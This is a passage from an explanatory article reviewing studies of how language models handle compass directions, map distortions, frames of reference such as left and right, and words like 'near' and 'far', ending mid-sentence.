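| walking south along the east side of a park | the bandstand in the centre | west |
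| walking east along the south side of a road that runs east to west | the road | north |
| walking south along the east shore of an island | the sea | east |
| the same, then turning round | the sea | east |

Each template has versions for eight directions of travel, including intermediate ones such as north-east, and for two possible sides per direction. The versions also vary the means of travel, from walking to unicycling, and the grammatical subject, from "I am" to "they are". This gives 5,760 questions, and random guessing would answer 12.5% of them correctly.

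GPT-3.5 Turbo did best of the eight models tested in 2024, with an accuracy of 0.60. A year later, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models in a follow-up paper, and the reasoning model o1 did best, with an accuracy of 0.92.

Neither the direction of travel nor turning round ever affects the answer in these questions. A simple program that ignored both and always named the side opposite the one mentioned would get the lake, park and road questions right and only the sea questions wrong. It would score 0.67, higher than any model in 2024.

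The prompt also told models to reply only with the answer, adding "No yapping". Reasoning models could still work through the question before answering, but the others had little chance to, so some of o1's lead may come from the prompt. Cohn and Blackwell now advise against that wording. They didn't give the questions to people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

### Where is the road?

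The road questions were by far the hardest. In 2024, all the models failed on the same 628 of the 5,760 questions, and 368 of those were about roads. In 2025, o1 got 55% of the road questions right. Each template supplies a sixth of the questions, so o1 must have got about 99% of the other questions right.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered every question from the other five templates correctly and every road question incorrectly. Cohn and Blackwell wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark, but training on the whole benchmark should have taught it the road answers too.

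GPT-4.5's errors suggest a simpler explanation. It seems to have taken "In which direction is the road?" to mean "Which way does the road run?" In 91% of cases, its answer was 90 degrees off and matched the line of the road. In the rest, it gave an invalid answer such as "north-south". A model that always read the question this way would never answer correctly. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest asking for the direction from the traveller, though they doubt that the ambiguity explains the whole effect.

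An answer 90 degrees off was also the most common kind of error for 11 of the models across all the templates. The correct answer in every template is at right angles to the line of travel, so an answer 90 degrees off always names the way the person is going or the way back. That looks like a fairly systematic mistake, though Cohn and Blackwell take it as a sign that the confusion isn't systematic, since mixing up the lake and the sea would put answers 180 degrees off.

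In *TurnBack (2025)*, a test in which models had to reverse a route, models often just swapped "north" for "south" and "left" for "right", and put the steps in the opposite order. That can work for a route, but it could cause errors in questions about someone walking along a lake shore, because the lake stays in the same compass direction when the walker turns round. Most of the models that Cohn and Blackwell examined closely did slightly worse when the walker turned round.

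The 2024 paper also included 100 easier questions, on which every model scored above 0.8. There was only one that all eight models got wrong. In it, a stadium's entrance faces north and the VIP section is on the left, and the models had to give the section's compass direction. The answer key gave east, which is right for someone walking in, but all the models answered west. West is also a reasonable answer, because it is to the left of someone looking out from the entrance.

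### Does it matter who is unicycling?

Accuracy varied with the means of travel and the grammatical subject, though neither affects the correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking, and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. Even o1 did best with hiking. Cohn and Blackwell speculate that this is because writers use compass directions more often when describing hikes, for instance in trail guides. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did worse with "she is" than with "he is", which they suggest may reflect a slight gender bias in its training data.

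A program applying a rule would not vary in this way, so the wording evidently affects how models reach an answer. But the effect was smaller in the better models, and people might also have trouble with a question about someone "perambulating" along a shore.

Some models also favoured one direction over its opposite. In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" 138 times when the correct answer was south, but "south" only ten times when it was north. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the correct answer was west and never made the reverse mistake. Other models favoured the opposite directions, so this doesn't look like a preference they learned from people.

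### A small model that scores 100%

A perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can picture a lake. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only a billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training. It initially scored 4.4%, well below what guessing would score. About 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question, usually the first, which is the direction of travel. After further training on about 78% of the benchmark, it scored 100%.

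They then left out parts of the training material to see what the model had learned:

| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, without turning round | the other five templates | 59% |
| All templates except the road | road | 100% |
| All, but without "unicycling" and "perambulating" | questions with those words | 100% |
| All, but without "north-east" and "south-west" | questions with those words | 33% |

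The model trained only on questions about the lake got every island question wrong. It had learned to name the opposite side, and nothing in its training questions showed that a different rule applies to the sea. Someone who knows what an island is could work out that rule without being told.

Andreakis and colleagues conclude that small models match sentence patterns and have no mental map. Their results fit that conclusion but are weak evidence about much larger models, which were trained on far more text about islands. They compared Gemma with the scores from 2024 and 2025 and did not run any recent large models themselves.

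Misreading the road questions explains GPT-4.5's answers better than training on the benchmark does, although the model could still have trained on part of it. When Andreakis and colleagues trained the small model on the other five templates, it got every road question right, whereas GPT-4.5 got none right. When they trained the small model on only three templates (the lake, the park and the island, without turning round), it got just 14% of the road questions right, but it also made mistakes when the walker turned round, which GPT-4.5 never did.

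Andreakis and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy to 99.91% by writing new training questions with different wording. The five remaining errors all involved someone unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road. The correct answer was north-east, but the model answered north-west, one of the two directions the road ran. A final round of additions raised accuracy to 100%.

### Compass questions without the lake

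QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell's set of formal questions, includes 99 about compass directions. In these questions, every place is a point, "north" means exactly due north, and "north-east" means any direction between due north and due east. The eight compass directions and "in the same place" make up the nine base relations.

Each relation can be written as two signs, one for east–west and one for north–south. East and north are plus, west and south are minus, and 0 means level. North is (0, +), north-east is (+, +) and south-east is (+, −). To find a converse, reverse the signs. To compose two relations, combine the signs for each axis separately:

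- Two equal signs give the same sign, and a sign combined with 0 stays as it is.
- A plus and a minus leave that axis open, because either distance could be the greater.

Suppose x is north-east of y, and y is south-east of z. Since x is east of y and y is east of z, x is somewhere to the east of z. But x is north of y and y is south of z, so x could be north of z, south of it or level with it. So x may be north-east, south-east or east of z. If y is instead south-west of z, the east–west position is also open, and all nine relations are possible.

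GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 did so in all three runs. Nearly all the models got every converse right, such as working out that B is south of A if A is north of B. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that pairs of opposite compass directions are common in training data.

Formal questions can be easier than everyday scenes because the prompt defines every relation and the answer follows from those definitions alone. A model doesn't need to know what a lake is or which parts of the sentence to ignore. The sign method also splits the task into two much simpler ones, one for each axis. Each works like the benchmark's calculus of "earlier", "later" and "at the same time", which was the easiest for models overall.

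But formal questions aren't easier for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on the lakes and islands in 2024, yet it and GPT-4o both failed one of the simplest formal questions, which relies on the rule that if x is north of y and y is north of z, then x is north of z. Formal questions may suit models that write out their steps, while everyday scenes may help models that answer immediately because the wording is more familiar. The three models with perfect scores are also newer than any of the large models in the published lake tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in scores comes from the questions.

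### Why is north-east harder than north?

Every model in the 2025 lake test except GPT-4.5 did better overall on north, south, east and west than on the directions in between. The o1 model also wrote more reasoning tokens for the in-between directions. Exceptions for single directions included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 83% right when the answer was south-east but only 61% when it was north.

People have trouble with diagonals too. They are worse at judging slanting lines than vertical or horizontal ones, a difference psychologists call the oblique effect. Stuart Appelle reviewed the evidence for this effect in people and animals in 1972. Similarly, Hayward and Tarr found that people remember an object's position more accurately when it is directly above, below or beside another object.

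A shared cause seems unlikely. The oblique effect concerns how people and animals perceive lines, and a model reading about a lake doesn't see any. Since animals show the effect, it can't depend on the names of directions. No one has shown that people do worse on these lake questions when the answer is north-east. Cohn and Blackwell mention the human effect but say they aren't suggesting the same cause.

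Cohn and Blackwell offer two other explanations. In the 2025 paper, they suggest that two-word names such as "north-east" may confuse a language model. In QSTRBench, they suggest that a direction such as north-east combines two simpler ones, so the model has to take two steps instead of one.

Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote more tokens for the in-between directions in the formal questions, and this pattern mostly remained when invented names replaced the usual ones, although south was an exception. This is evidence that the names are not the whole explanation. It fits the two-step account, because north-east involves both axes whatever it is called.

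The small Gemma model, however, doesn't seem to have worked in two steps. When its training questions left out "north-east" and "south-west" but included north, east and the other two diagonals, its score fell to 33%. A model that built north-east from north and east should still have scored well, so Gemma had apparently learned each direction as a separate label. Larger models may work differently, and o1's extra tokens suggest it did. Writers presumably also use "north" more often than "north-east", which could add to the gap.

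Cohn and Blackwell suggest testing languages whose names for the in-between directions aren't built from the main ones, such as Finnish, where north-east is *koillinen*. If the gap disappeared in Finnish, the two-part names would be the likely cause. If it remained, the two-step account would be more plausible, although models have less Finnish text to learn from.

### San Diego and Reno

People's errors with real maps have a different cause. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (Stevens and Coupe, 1978), people in San Diego, California, drew a line on a circle from memory to show the direction of Reno, Nevada. Most drew it pointing north-east, but Reno is north-west of San Diego. They did not realise how far east the southern end of California reaches.

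Stevens and Coupe explain this by proposing that people remember the direction between two places only if both are in the same larger unit, such as a state. Otherwise, people work it out from the positions of the larger units. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people conclude that Reno is east of San Diego. Similarly, Toronto is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, but most participants thought it was north, because Canada is mostly north of the United States.

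Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes as people. They wrote 14 questions about the direction from one city to another and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each question ten times. In seven of the questions, the relative positions of the larger regions containing the cities suggested the wrong answer. GPT-4 was right 32.9% of the time on those seven and 85.7% of the time on the others, compared with 15.7% and 85.7% for GPT-3.5 and 7.1% and 88.6% for Llama 2.

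These are the seven questions prone to the human error, with the number of correct answers out of ten:

| From and to | Answer key | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | north-east | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego to Reno | north-west | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | north-east | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | south-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland to Toronto | south-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
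| Monaco to Chicago | south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two questions are based on another human error described by the psychologist Barbara Tversky. People tend to picture Europe and the United States as level with each other, although Europe is mostly further north. All three models usually said, wrongly, that Chicago was north-west of Monaco and Philadelphia north-west of Rome, but they correctly said that New York was north-west of Lisbon. A model that answered "north-west" for any American city seen from Europe would give the same answers.

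Fulman and colleagues' sorting of the questions is also debatable. They counted the direction from New York to Quito among the seven unaffected questions, but GPT-4 got it wrong all ten times. It said south-east, but Quito is slightly west of New York. South America is mostly south-east of North America, so the larger unit seems to have misled the model here too.

The seven error-prone questions are also harder because the correct direction in most of them is close to due north, south, east or west, so a small mistake is enough to change the answer. On a flat map, for example, Toronto is only four degrees south of due east from Portland. The correct direction is an average of 12 degrees from the nearest main direction in the error-prone questions, compared with 19 in the others. Fulman and colleagues note that smaller angles generally went with lower accuracy. There were exceptions, such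 as the direction from Lisbon to New York, which every model got right even though it is only two degrees off due west.

### North-east on the globe

For three of the seven questions, the right answer depends on whether "direction" refers to a flat map or the globe. The shortest route over the globe sets off at a bearing, measured clockwise from north, that satisfies

tan(bearing) = sin Δλ · cos φ₂ ÷ (cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ)

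Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the start and the destination, and Δλ is the difference in longitude. From Portland to Toronto, the formula gives 0.496 ÷ 0.108, which corresponds to a bearing of about 78 degrees. A plane taking the shortest route would set off 12 degrees north of east, even though Toronto is further south than Portland. The routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Rome to Philadelphia also start out north-west.

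*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a large test of reasoning about coordinates, uses this kind of bearing in its answer key. In one example, the direction from Vancouver to a point in southern Nigeria is north-east, although Nigeria is about 43 degrees of latitude further south. A model that answered Fulman and colleagues' question about Toronto this way would be marked wrong.

GPT-4 was probably not working out flight paths, and most people who ask whether Toronto is north of Portland are thinking of latitude. Even without the three disputed questions, GPT-4 scores 23 out of 40 (58%) on the error-prone questions, well below its 86% on the others. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still have much larger gaps.

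### Distorted maps or repeated text?

Fulman and colleagues suggest several ways a model could make these mistakes without a mental map. People may write down their own errors, or simplify geography, for example by saying that the United States is south of Canada. Models may also follow such associations even when they conflict with the facts.

Direct repetition of training text can't explain every answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 always got the direction from Memphis to Milwaukee wrong, usually answering north-west, though few people can have written that Milwaukee is north-west of Memphis. The models more likely relied on the positions of the states, since Wisconsin is mostly west of Tennessee. That would resemble the inference that Stevens and Coupe attribute to people.

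Training text may also help a model avoid the error. GPT-3.5 was right eight times out of ten about San Diego and Reno, psychology's best-known example of the error, but only three times out of 60 on the other six questions. Its training text may have mentioned that Reno is surprisingly far west. This is a guess, though, because GPT-4 got the same question right only twice.

The clearest difference from people is that the models had the information they needed to work out the direction. According to Stevens and Coupe, people make the error because they never stored the direction between the two cities. Fulman and colleagues report that the models could recall accurate coordinates when asked, and that GPT-4 got the direction between Portland and Toronto wrong although it printed the correct coordinates for both.

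Results from *GPSBench* support this. Truong and colleagues used 22 questions that appear to come from a workshop paper, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), by Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf. Ten test for the San Diego–Reno error and four for the Europe–America one, and both groups include control questions. Without coordinates, accuracy was 70% on the first group and 50% on the second. Both rose to 100% when the prompt included each city's coordinates, which meant a model only had to compare two latitudes or two longitudes.

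The scores without coordinates are no better than GPT-4's 75% and 50% in the workshop paper, so newer models may still make these errors when they answer directly, although 14 questions are too few to establish much.

The other eight questions, about which city is nearer or further west, scored 0% with and without coordinates. Half of them appear to be controls, such as whether Houston or Austin is closer to Dallas, which GPT-4 had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Truong and colleagues attribute the zeros to deeper limitations in spatial reasoning. A fault in the prompt or scoring seems more likely, because they describe all 22 questions as being about directions such as north-east, which is not true of these eight.

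Current reasoning models should do better if they recall the coordinates before answering. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on calculating bearings from coordinates, which is harder than comparing latitudes. But no one appears to have published a test of late-2026 reasoning models on the San Diego question and similar ones.

Invented countries would make a better test than famous cities, because no existing text would contain the answers. A tester could describe two countries, one mostly west of the other, with a few cities whose positions go against that pattern, and then ask for the directions between those cities. If a model still answered according to the countries' positions, it would be making the inference that Stevens and Coupe describe. People could take the same test.

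## Can models tell whose viewpoint a direction depends on?

North is the same direction for everyone at a table, but left is not. *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space* gives the example of a host who says that the glass on the left contains wine and the glass on the right contains poison. The guests need to know which way the host is facing to tell which glass is safe.

Models can fail in two ways with words like "left". They may use a different frame of reference from the one people would use, such as taking "left of the car" to mean the driver's left when nearly everyone means their own. Or they may use the right frame but get the side wrong when converting a direction from one viewpoint to another. Researchers can test for the first failure with ambiguous sentences and for the second with sentences that state the frame.

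### Downhill of the doorway

Speakers of Tzeltal can say that a machete is standing "downhillwards of the doorway". *Time and Space in Tzeltal* reports that this uphill-downhill axis follows the overall slope of the land, which falls towards the north, and that speakers use it for objects of any size. For things that nearly touch, they use an intrinsic frame built from words for body parts, as in "the man is standing at the car's front". They have no systematic left and right based on the speaker's view. Shusterman and Li compare "uphill" with "uptown" in Manhattan. Tzeltal speakers use "uphill" well beyond the hill they live on, whereas New Yorkers don't use "uptown" for places off the island, though in principle they could.

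*Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* lists other languages that, like Tzeltal, have no relative frame: Arrernte and Guugu Yimithirr in Australia, and the Tamil of some communities in India.

Researchers disagree about what this shows about thought. In Levinson's experiment with toy animals, most Tzeltal speakers kept the row facing the same compass direction after turning round, which he took as evidence that language shapes how people remember space. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, found that English speakers could give either result depending on the available landmarks. If so, the surroundings might explain the difference between the Dutch and Tzeltal groups. Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that Li and Gleitman had failed to separate two frames of reference.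 People who line up toys with a landmark on the table are using the toys' position relative to that landmark, not a fixed bearing such as south. The argument continued in 2011, with what Bohnemeyer and Levinson call "a certain amount of cross-talk".

Tests of a model's language can leave this dispute aside, because both sides accept that communities differ in how they talk about space.

### Whose left do English speakers mean?

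For *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), Liu, Emerson and Collier collected English captions for photographs. Annotators saw two photographs containing the same kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and chose a spatial relation that was true in one and false in the other. At least three other people then checked each caption and were told to accept it if it was true in either the relative or the intrinsic frame.

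Of the 616 true captions about left and right, 518 (84%) used the relative frame and 68 (11%) the intrinsic frame. The other 30 were true in both. Captions that mentioned a person used the intrinsic frame more often (16%) than other captions did (9%). This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The 84% figure probably overstates how often people choose the relative frame when they have a choice. It appears to include reference objects such as bowls, which have no left or right of their own, so only the relative frame applies. People looking at a photograph are also outside the scene, which makes their own view the obvious one to use.

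English speakers also differ in the frames they prefer. Liu and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Cris Edmonds-Wathen in which schoolchildren on Croker Island in Australia described drawings of a person and a tree. Speakers of Standard Australian English preferred the relative frame for "in front of" and "behind", whereas speakers of Aboriginal English preferred the intrinsic one. The choice of viewpoint can also depend on the listener. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people giving instructions to a robot prefer to use the robot's viewpoint. A model that always took the speaker's viewpoint would match most English photo captions, but it could misunderstand someone who used the model's viewpoint to help it.

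### Cows, boxes, cars and pens

The most detailed test from text alone comes from Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *FoREST*. They generated short scenes by combining 20 everyday objects with "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind". The possible readings depend on the reference object:

- A cow has a front, but nothing goes inside it. A cat "to the right of the cow" may be on the viewer's right or by the cow's right flank.
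- A box has no front, but it can hold a cat, so the cat may be in the right-hand part of the box or outside it.
- A car has a front and an inside, which gives four readings.
- A pen has neither, so only the viewer's right makes sense.

The first set has 1,528 scenes without any clarification. A second set of 2,824 clear scenes adds phrases such as "from the cow's perspective" or "inside". When the reference object has a front, the scene also says which way it faces. The model must give the direction as seen from the camera or from the reference object, choosing from left, right, front and back.

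In one ambiguous scene, a cat is to the right of a dog that faces the camera. Where is the cat from the camera's perspective? If the description is relative, the answer is "right". If it is intrinsic, the cat is by the dog's right side, which is the camera's left. The scoring accepts both answers. (The worked example in the paper has the two the wrong way round, but the results fit the correct version.)

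The following table shows which frame the models assumed for animals and other reference objects in the cow's category when they answered without examples or explanation. It leaves out cases where both frames give the same answer.

| Model | Question from the camera: relative / intrinsic | Question from the reference object: relative / intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48% / 52% | 61% / 39% |
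| Qwen2 72B | 97% / 3% | 9% / 91% |
| GPT-4o | 84% / 15% | 22% / 78% |

On questions from the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o seems to share the English preference almost exactly. But it switches frames when asked about the same description from the animal's viewpoint. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o and Qwen2 mostly repeated the word in the description. If the description contains "right" and the model answers "right", the scoring counts the answer as relative when the question is from the camera's viewpoint and intrinsic when it is from the animal's. Premsri and Kordjamshidi suspect that Qwen2 did this, and note a similar bias in GPT-4o.

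A more charitable explanation is that the models took the question as a hint about whose viewpoint the description used, as a person might. The clear scenes make this explanation less plausible because they state the viewpoint.

### Naming the frame doesn't do the conversion

In half of the columns below, the description and the question share a viewpoint, so repeating the description's direction word is always correct. In the other half, the model has to convert between viewpoints. Repeating the word would then be correct only about 25% of the time, if the reference object faces each of the four ways equally often. For example, a cow's right is also the camera's right only when the cow faces away from the camera.

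The figures are percentages of correct answers for scenes in which the located object is outside the reference object. "Frame first" is a prompt that asks the model to state whose viewpoint the direction uses, whether one object is inside the other, and roughly how far apart they are. The model then writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. Both longer prompts include four worked examples.

| Model and prompt | Camera to camera | Object to object | Object to camera | Camera to object |
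|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, answer only | 45 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B, steps | 58 | 57 | 46 | 56 |
| Llama 3 70B, frame first | 48 | 65 | 43 | 55 |
| Qwen2 72B, answer only | 95 | 89 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen2 72B, steps | 81 | 84 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen2 72B, frame first | 98 | 87 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 80 | 89 | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, steps | 82 | 91 | 76 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, frame first | 98 | 96 | 72 | 49 |

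When Qwen2 did not write out its steps, it was not much better at converting directions than a program that repeats the word it is given. Writing out steps helped all three models convert into the camera's view, especially GPT-4o. Also asking the models to name the frame raised the scores of Qwen2 and GPT-4o when both viewpoints were the camera's, but it usually did not improve conversion and sometimes made it worse. This is good evidence that recognising a frame and converting between frames are separate abilities.

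It's unclear why GPT-4o converted from the object's view to the camera's so much better than the other way round, since both conversions require the same size of turn. Llama 3 had a more basic problem, often swapping left and right where it should have kept them. Premsri and Kordjamshidi suggest this may be because it was the only one of the three models without visual training, but three models are too few to tell.

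Prompting also changed which frame GPT-4o assumed in the ambiguous scenes. On camera questions about the cow and similar objects, its share of relative readings fell from 84% to 42% with written steps, and to 26% when it named the frame first. That took it further from the English preference in Liu and colleagues' captions. Its accuracy on all the ambiguous camera questions fell from 96% with the simplest prompt to 81% with the longest. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model can get full marks on these questions by repeating the direction word, and can make mistakes if it tries to convert it.

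Premsri and Kordjamshidi also asked models to name the frame. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o was right 88% of the time when a phrase such as "from my perspective" indicated the frame, but only 12.5% when the objects alone determined it, as with the pen. It tended to call such scenes intrinsic, even though a pen has no front. The prompt's definitions partly explain this. They described the intrinsic frame as using the reference object's facing direction "if B has one", and the relative frame as involving a third thing that provides the viewpoint, but "The book is to the left of a pen" mentions no third thing.

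No people took this test, so the scores can't show how far the models fall short of human speakers. Pan and colleagues, whose benchmark describes each relation in all three frames of reference, did run a pilot with people. Its results suggest that people also find it hard to change viewpoint from text alone.

### A basketball, a car and a bystander

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with images, using the nine models from their study of balls. They placed a basketball at different points around a car, a horse, a sofa or one of seven other objects with a clear front. A woman also stood in the scene, facing sideways. The word "left" in "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" could therefore mean the camera's left, the car's or the woman's.

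When the question named no viewpoint, six of the models, including GPT-4o, gave answers that best fitted the camera's view. The other three showed no clear preference and often reported objects that weren't in the picture. GPT-4o strongly preferred the camera's view for "left" and "right", but hardly at all for "in front of" and "behind".

Naming the viewpoint in the question helped little. GPT-4o answered 78% of the questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint, but averaged about 51% from the car's and the woman's, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o therefore chose a frame much as English speakers do, but could not use the others when asked. Naming the camera's viewpoint made some models less accurate, lowering the score of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model, by 15 percentage points.

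Lee and colleagues also measured whether each model's answers were consistent with one another. One measure uses symmetry. A ball 30 degrees to one side of the front should be as likely to count as "in front" as a ball 30 degrees to the other side. Another compares opposites:

inconsistency = √(average of (*p*(left) + *p*(right) − 1)²)

Here *p*(left) is the model's probability of answering "yes" to "left", rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the model gives 0.8 for "left" and 0.5 for "right" at the same position, the two add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random answers on this measure.

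The measure for opposites is a little unfair, though. If the ball is directly in front of the car, a person would say it's neither to the left nor to the right. The two probabilities would then add up to about 0, which counts as a large inconsistency under the formula. The symmetry measure doesn't have this problem.

### English conventions in Tamil and Hausa

Languages with a relative frame differ in how they carry the viewer's directions over to an object. Lee and colleagues use three as examples:

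| Language | Ball on the side nearest the viewer | Ball on the viewer's left |
|---|---|---|
| English | in front | left |
| Tamil | in front | right |
| Hausa | behind | left |

Lee and colleagues machine-translated their questions into 108 other languages and gave them to GPT-4o without naming a viewpoint. Its answers favoured the relative frame in nearly all of these languages. In Tamil and Hausa, they fitted the English convention better than the one in the table. The researchers therefore worry that English conventions dominate those of other languages in such models.

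The evidence for Hausa and Tamil is weak, though the worry is reasonable. On a scale where 0 is a perfect fit, GPT-4o's distance from the English convention was 0.36 in English, 0.40 in Tamil and 0.41 in Hausa. Random answers in the English test scored about 0.46, so the fit in Tamil and Hausa was poor. The machine translations may also have introduced errors.

Assigning each language one convention is also a simplification. Hausa allows the English reading, although speakers favour it less, and some Tamil communities don't use a relative frame at all. Beller and colleagues note that where a language allows several frames, speakers switch between them depending on the situation and the objects. The languages that differ most from English are hard to include in this kind of test, because a tester can't translate "left" into Guugu Yimithirr.

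People's conventions can also shift under the influence of a dominant language. Lee and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bohnemeyer and others, which found that speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used the Spanish convention more often in their own language. GPT-4o may prefer English conventions for a similar reason, because much of the multilingual text used to train such models consists of translated English captions.

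### Which side is left for someone lying down?

*SpatialText* describes real rooms in words. Its annotators wrote about 100 photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms in three styles. "Egocentric" descriptions used an observer's viewpoint or an object's own sides, "allocentric" ones used compass directions or other fixed references, and "hybrid" ones mixed the two. There were 485 questions, and random answers would score about 25%. These are the results for five of the eight models:

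| Model | Egocentric (46 questions) | Allocentric (231) | Hybrid (208) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 80% | 60% |
| OpenPangu 7B | 52% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 64% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 37% | 26% |

All the models except DeepSeek-V3.2 are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The paper concludes that models reason well with fixed directions but fail badly when they have to take someone's viewpoint.

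The scores only weakly support that conclusion. None of the 46 egocentric questions was in the category that tests changes of viewpoint. The questions in that category all used the other two styles of description, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86% of them right. Its low egocentric score comes mainly from 28 questions about where things were, of which it got 12 right. The egocentric category also combines the relative and intrinsic frames. With a description like "to the left of the bed", a model may go wrong because it used a different frame from the annotator, and there is no human score to show how often people would do the same.

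The paper's most striking example is the "bed-north hallucination". Someone is lying on their back with their head to the north, and the model has to work out which direction is on their left. Models tended to answer west, but the correct answer is east. A man standing and facing north has west on his left. If he falls straight backwards, west stays on his left, but his head now points south. To point his head north, he has to make a half turn while still on his back, which puts east on his left.

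The paper attributes the error to the habit of pairing "left" with "west". That's possible, but a model might also have confused a head that points north with a face that looks north, since someone who faces north does have west on their left. Asking the question with the person's head pointing south would separate these explanations. A model that pairs the words would still answer west, while one that mistakes the head's direction for the face's would answer east. Asking about a person lying face down, with the head still pointing north, would not separate them, because the answer would be west under both. The paper doesn't report how often the error occurred or whether DeepSeek-V3.2 made it.

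These results are therefore weak evidence about frontier models. On the questions about changing viewpoint, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 percentage points higher than any of the smaller models in the main results, so models may have much less difficulty with these questions as they improve.

### Models that know the parts but can't combine them

Newer studies, which mostly use images, find that models still have difficulty converting between viewpoints. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side. Most did worse than chance, and about three-quarters of their errors reproduced the camera's view. The models did well on separate questions about what other people know or believe, and they rotated the characters better than chance when no other person was involved, but they failed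 when a task required both abilities.

Reasoning models might do better, but they could get a higher score by using a shortcut, such as swapping left and right whenever someone faces the camera. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests several of these models on a task with a rotating figure, to see whether their reasoning brings a genuine improvement or relies on simple heuristics. Models that swap left and right would also get some of Premsri and Kordjamshidi's questions right, but not those in which the cow stands sideways.

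*LeRF* (2026) describes a system that works out which way the named person or object faces and builds its axes before answering. When asked how many people were on a cat's right, the system correctly answered two, while the models it was compared with answered one. The paper's examples show that models can find the correct people and objects in a picture and still answer from the camera's viewpoint, but the researchers selected these examples to show the system's strengths.

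Something similar happens in text. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, models handled compass directions better than relative directions such as forward and left. Some wrote down the correct heading but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the error must have occurred when they converted between the two kinds of direction. They also had trouble turning compass directions into relative ones when the task had no explicit grid.

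Better conversion still wouldn't determine which frame to use when a speaker doesn't specify one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, trained models to describe a scene from both viewpoints. When asked to find the plant to the right of a sofa that faces the viewer, such a model can report which plant is on the viewer's right and which is on the sofa's. That is useful for a robot, which might otherwise fetch the wrong plant, but it doesn't show which one the speaker probably meant. A robot that can't ask would need something like Liu and colleagues' counts, but collected from people talking to robots instead of captioning photographs.

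## What do models take "near", "far", "this" and "that" to mean?

"Near" and "far" have no fixed boundary in metres. A café near a museum is still near it after being moved one metre further away, but not after enough such moves. Where "near" stops applying depends on the scale of the scene, as with Schwertfeger's desk, home and city, and on the size of the objects and the speaker's purpose. A bench 50 metres from a cathedral is near it, but at that distance from a lost earring it probably isn't. A letting agent may call a flat "near the station" when a tenant with two suitcases wouldn't.

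Geographers have studied how people use words like "near" for real places. Worboys (2001), in *Nearness relations in environmental space*, described an experiment on "near" itself. Aflaki, Stock and colleagues (2022), in *What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?*, compared the distances at which different prepositions are acceptable, and found that people use "next to" and "adjacent to" over a wide range of distances, unlike "beside". "In", "at" and "on" can also express nearness, so someone who says they are "in Trafalgar Square" may only be close to it.

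Programs that search maps need a number all the same. Chen, Vasardani and Winter (2016), in *Geo-referencing Places from Everyday Natural Language Place Descriptions*, calculate how far "near" reaches with a simple formula:

*d* = α + β × (area of the reference object) + γ × (area of the surroundings)

Here α is a constant, and β and γ make *d* grow with the size of the reference object and the scale of the description. "Near the park" therefore covers more ground than "near the kiosk", and both phrases cover more ground when the description is of a whole city than when it is of a few streets. The formula has no term for purpose. Chen and colleagues left out "far" because it rules out so little of the map.

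### Where "close" turns into "far"

Even if people have no fixed boundary between near and far, researchers can still test where a model's boundary lies and what moves it. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested this on eight small models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters. They asked about wards, the small districts used in local elections, in the UK's metropolitan areas. Some were yes/no questions, such as whether one ward was close to another. Others asked which of three wards was close to a fourth, or far from it.

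The answer key counted wards up to 47.76 km apart as close and all others as far. The paper calls this figure the mean of the distances in one place and the median in another. The models weren't told about it, and the researchers worked out each model's own boundary in three steps:

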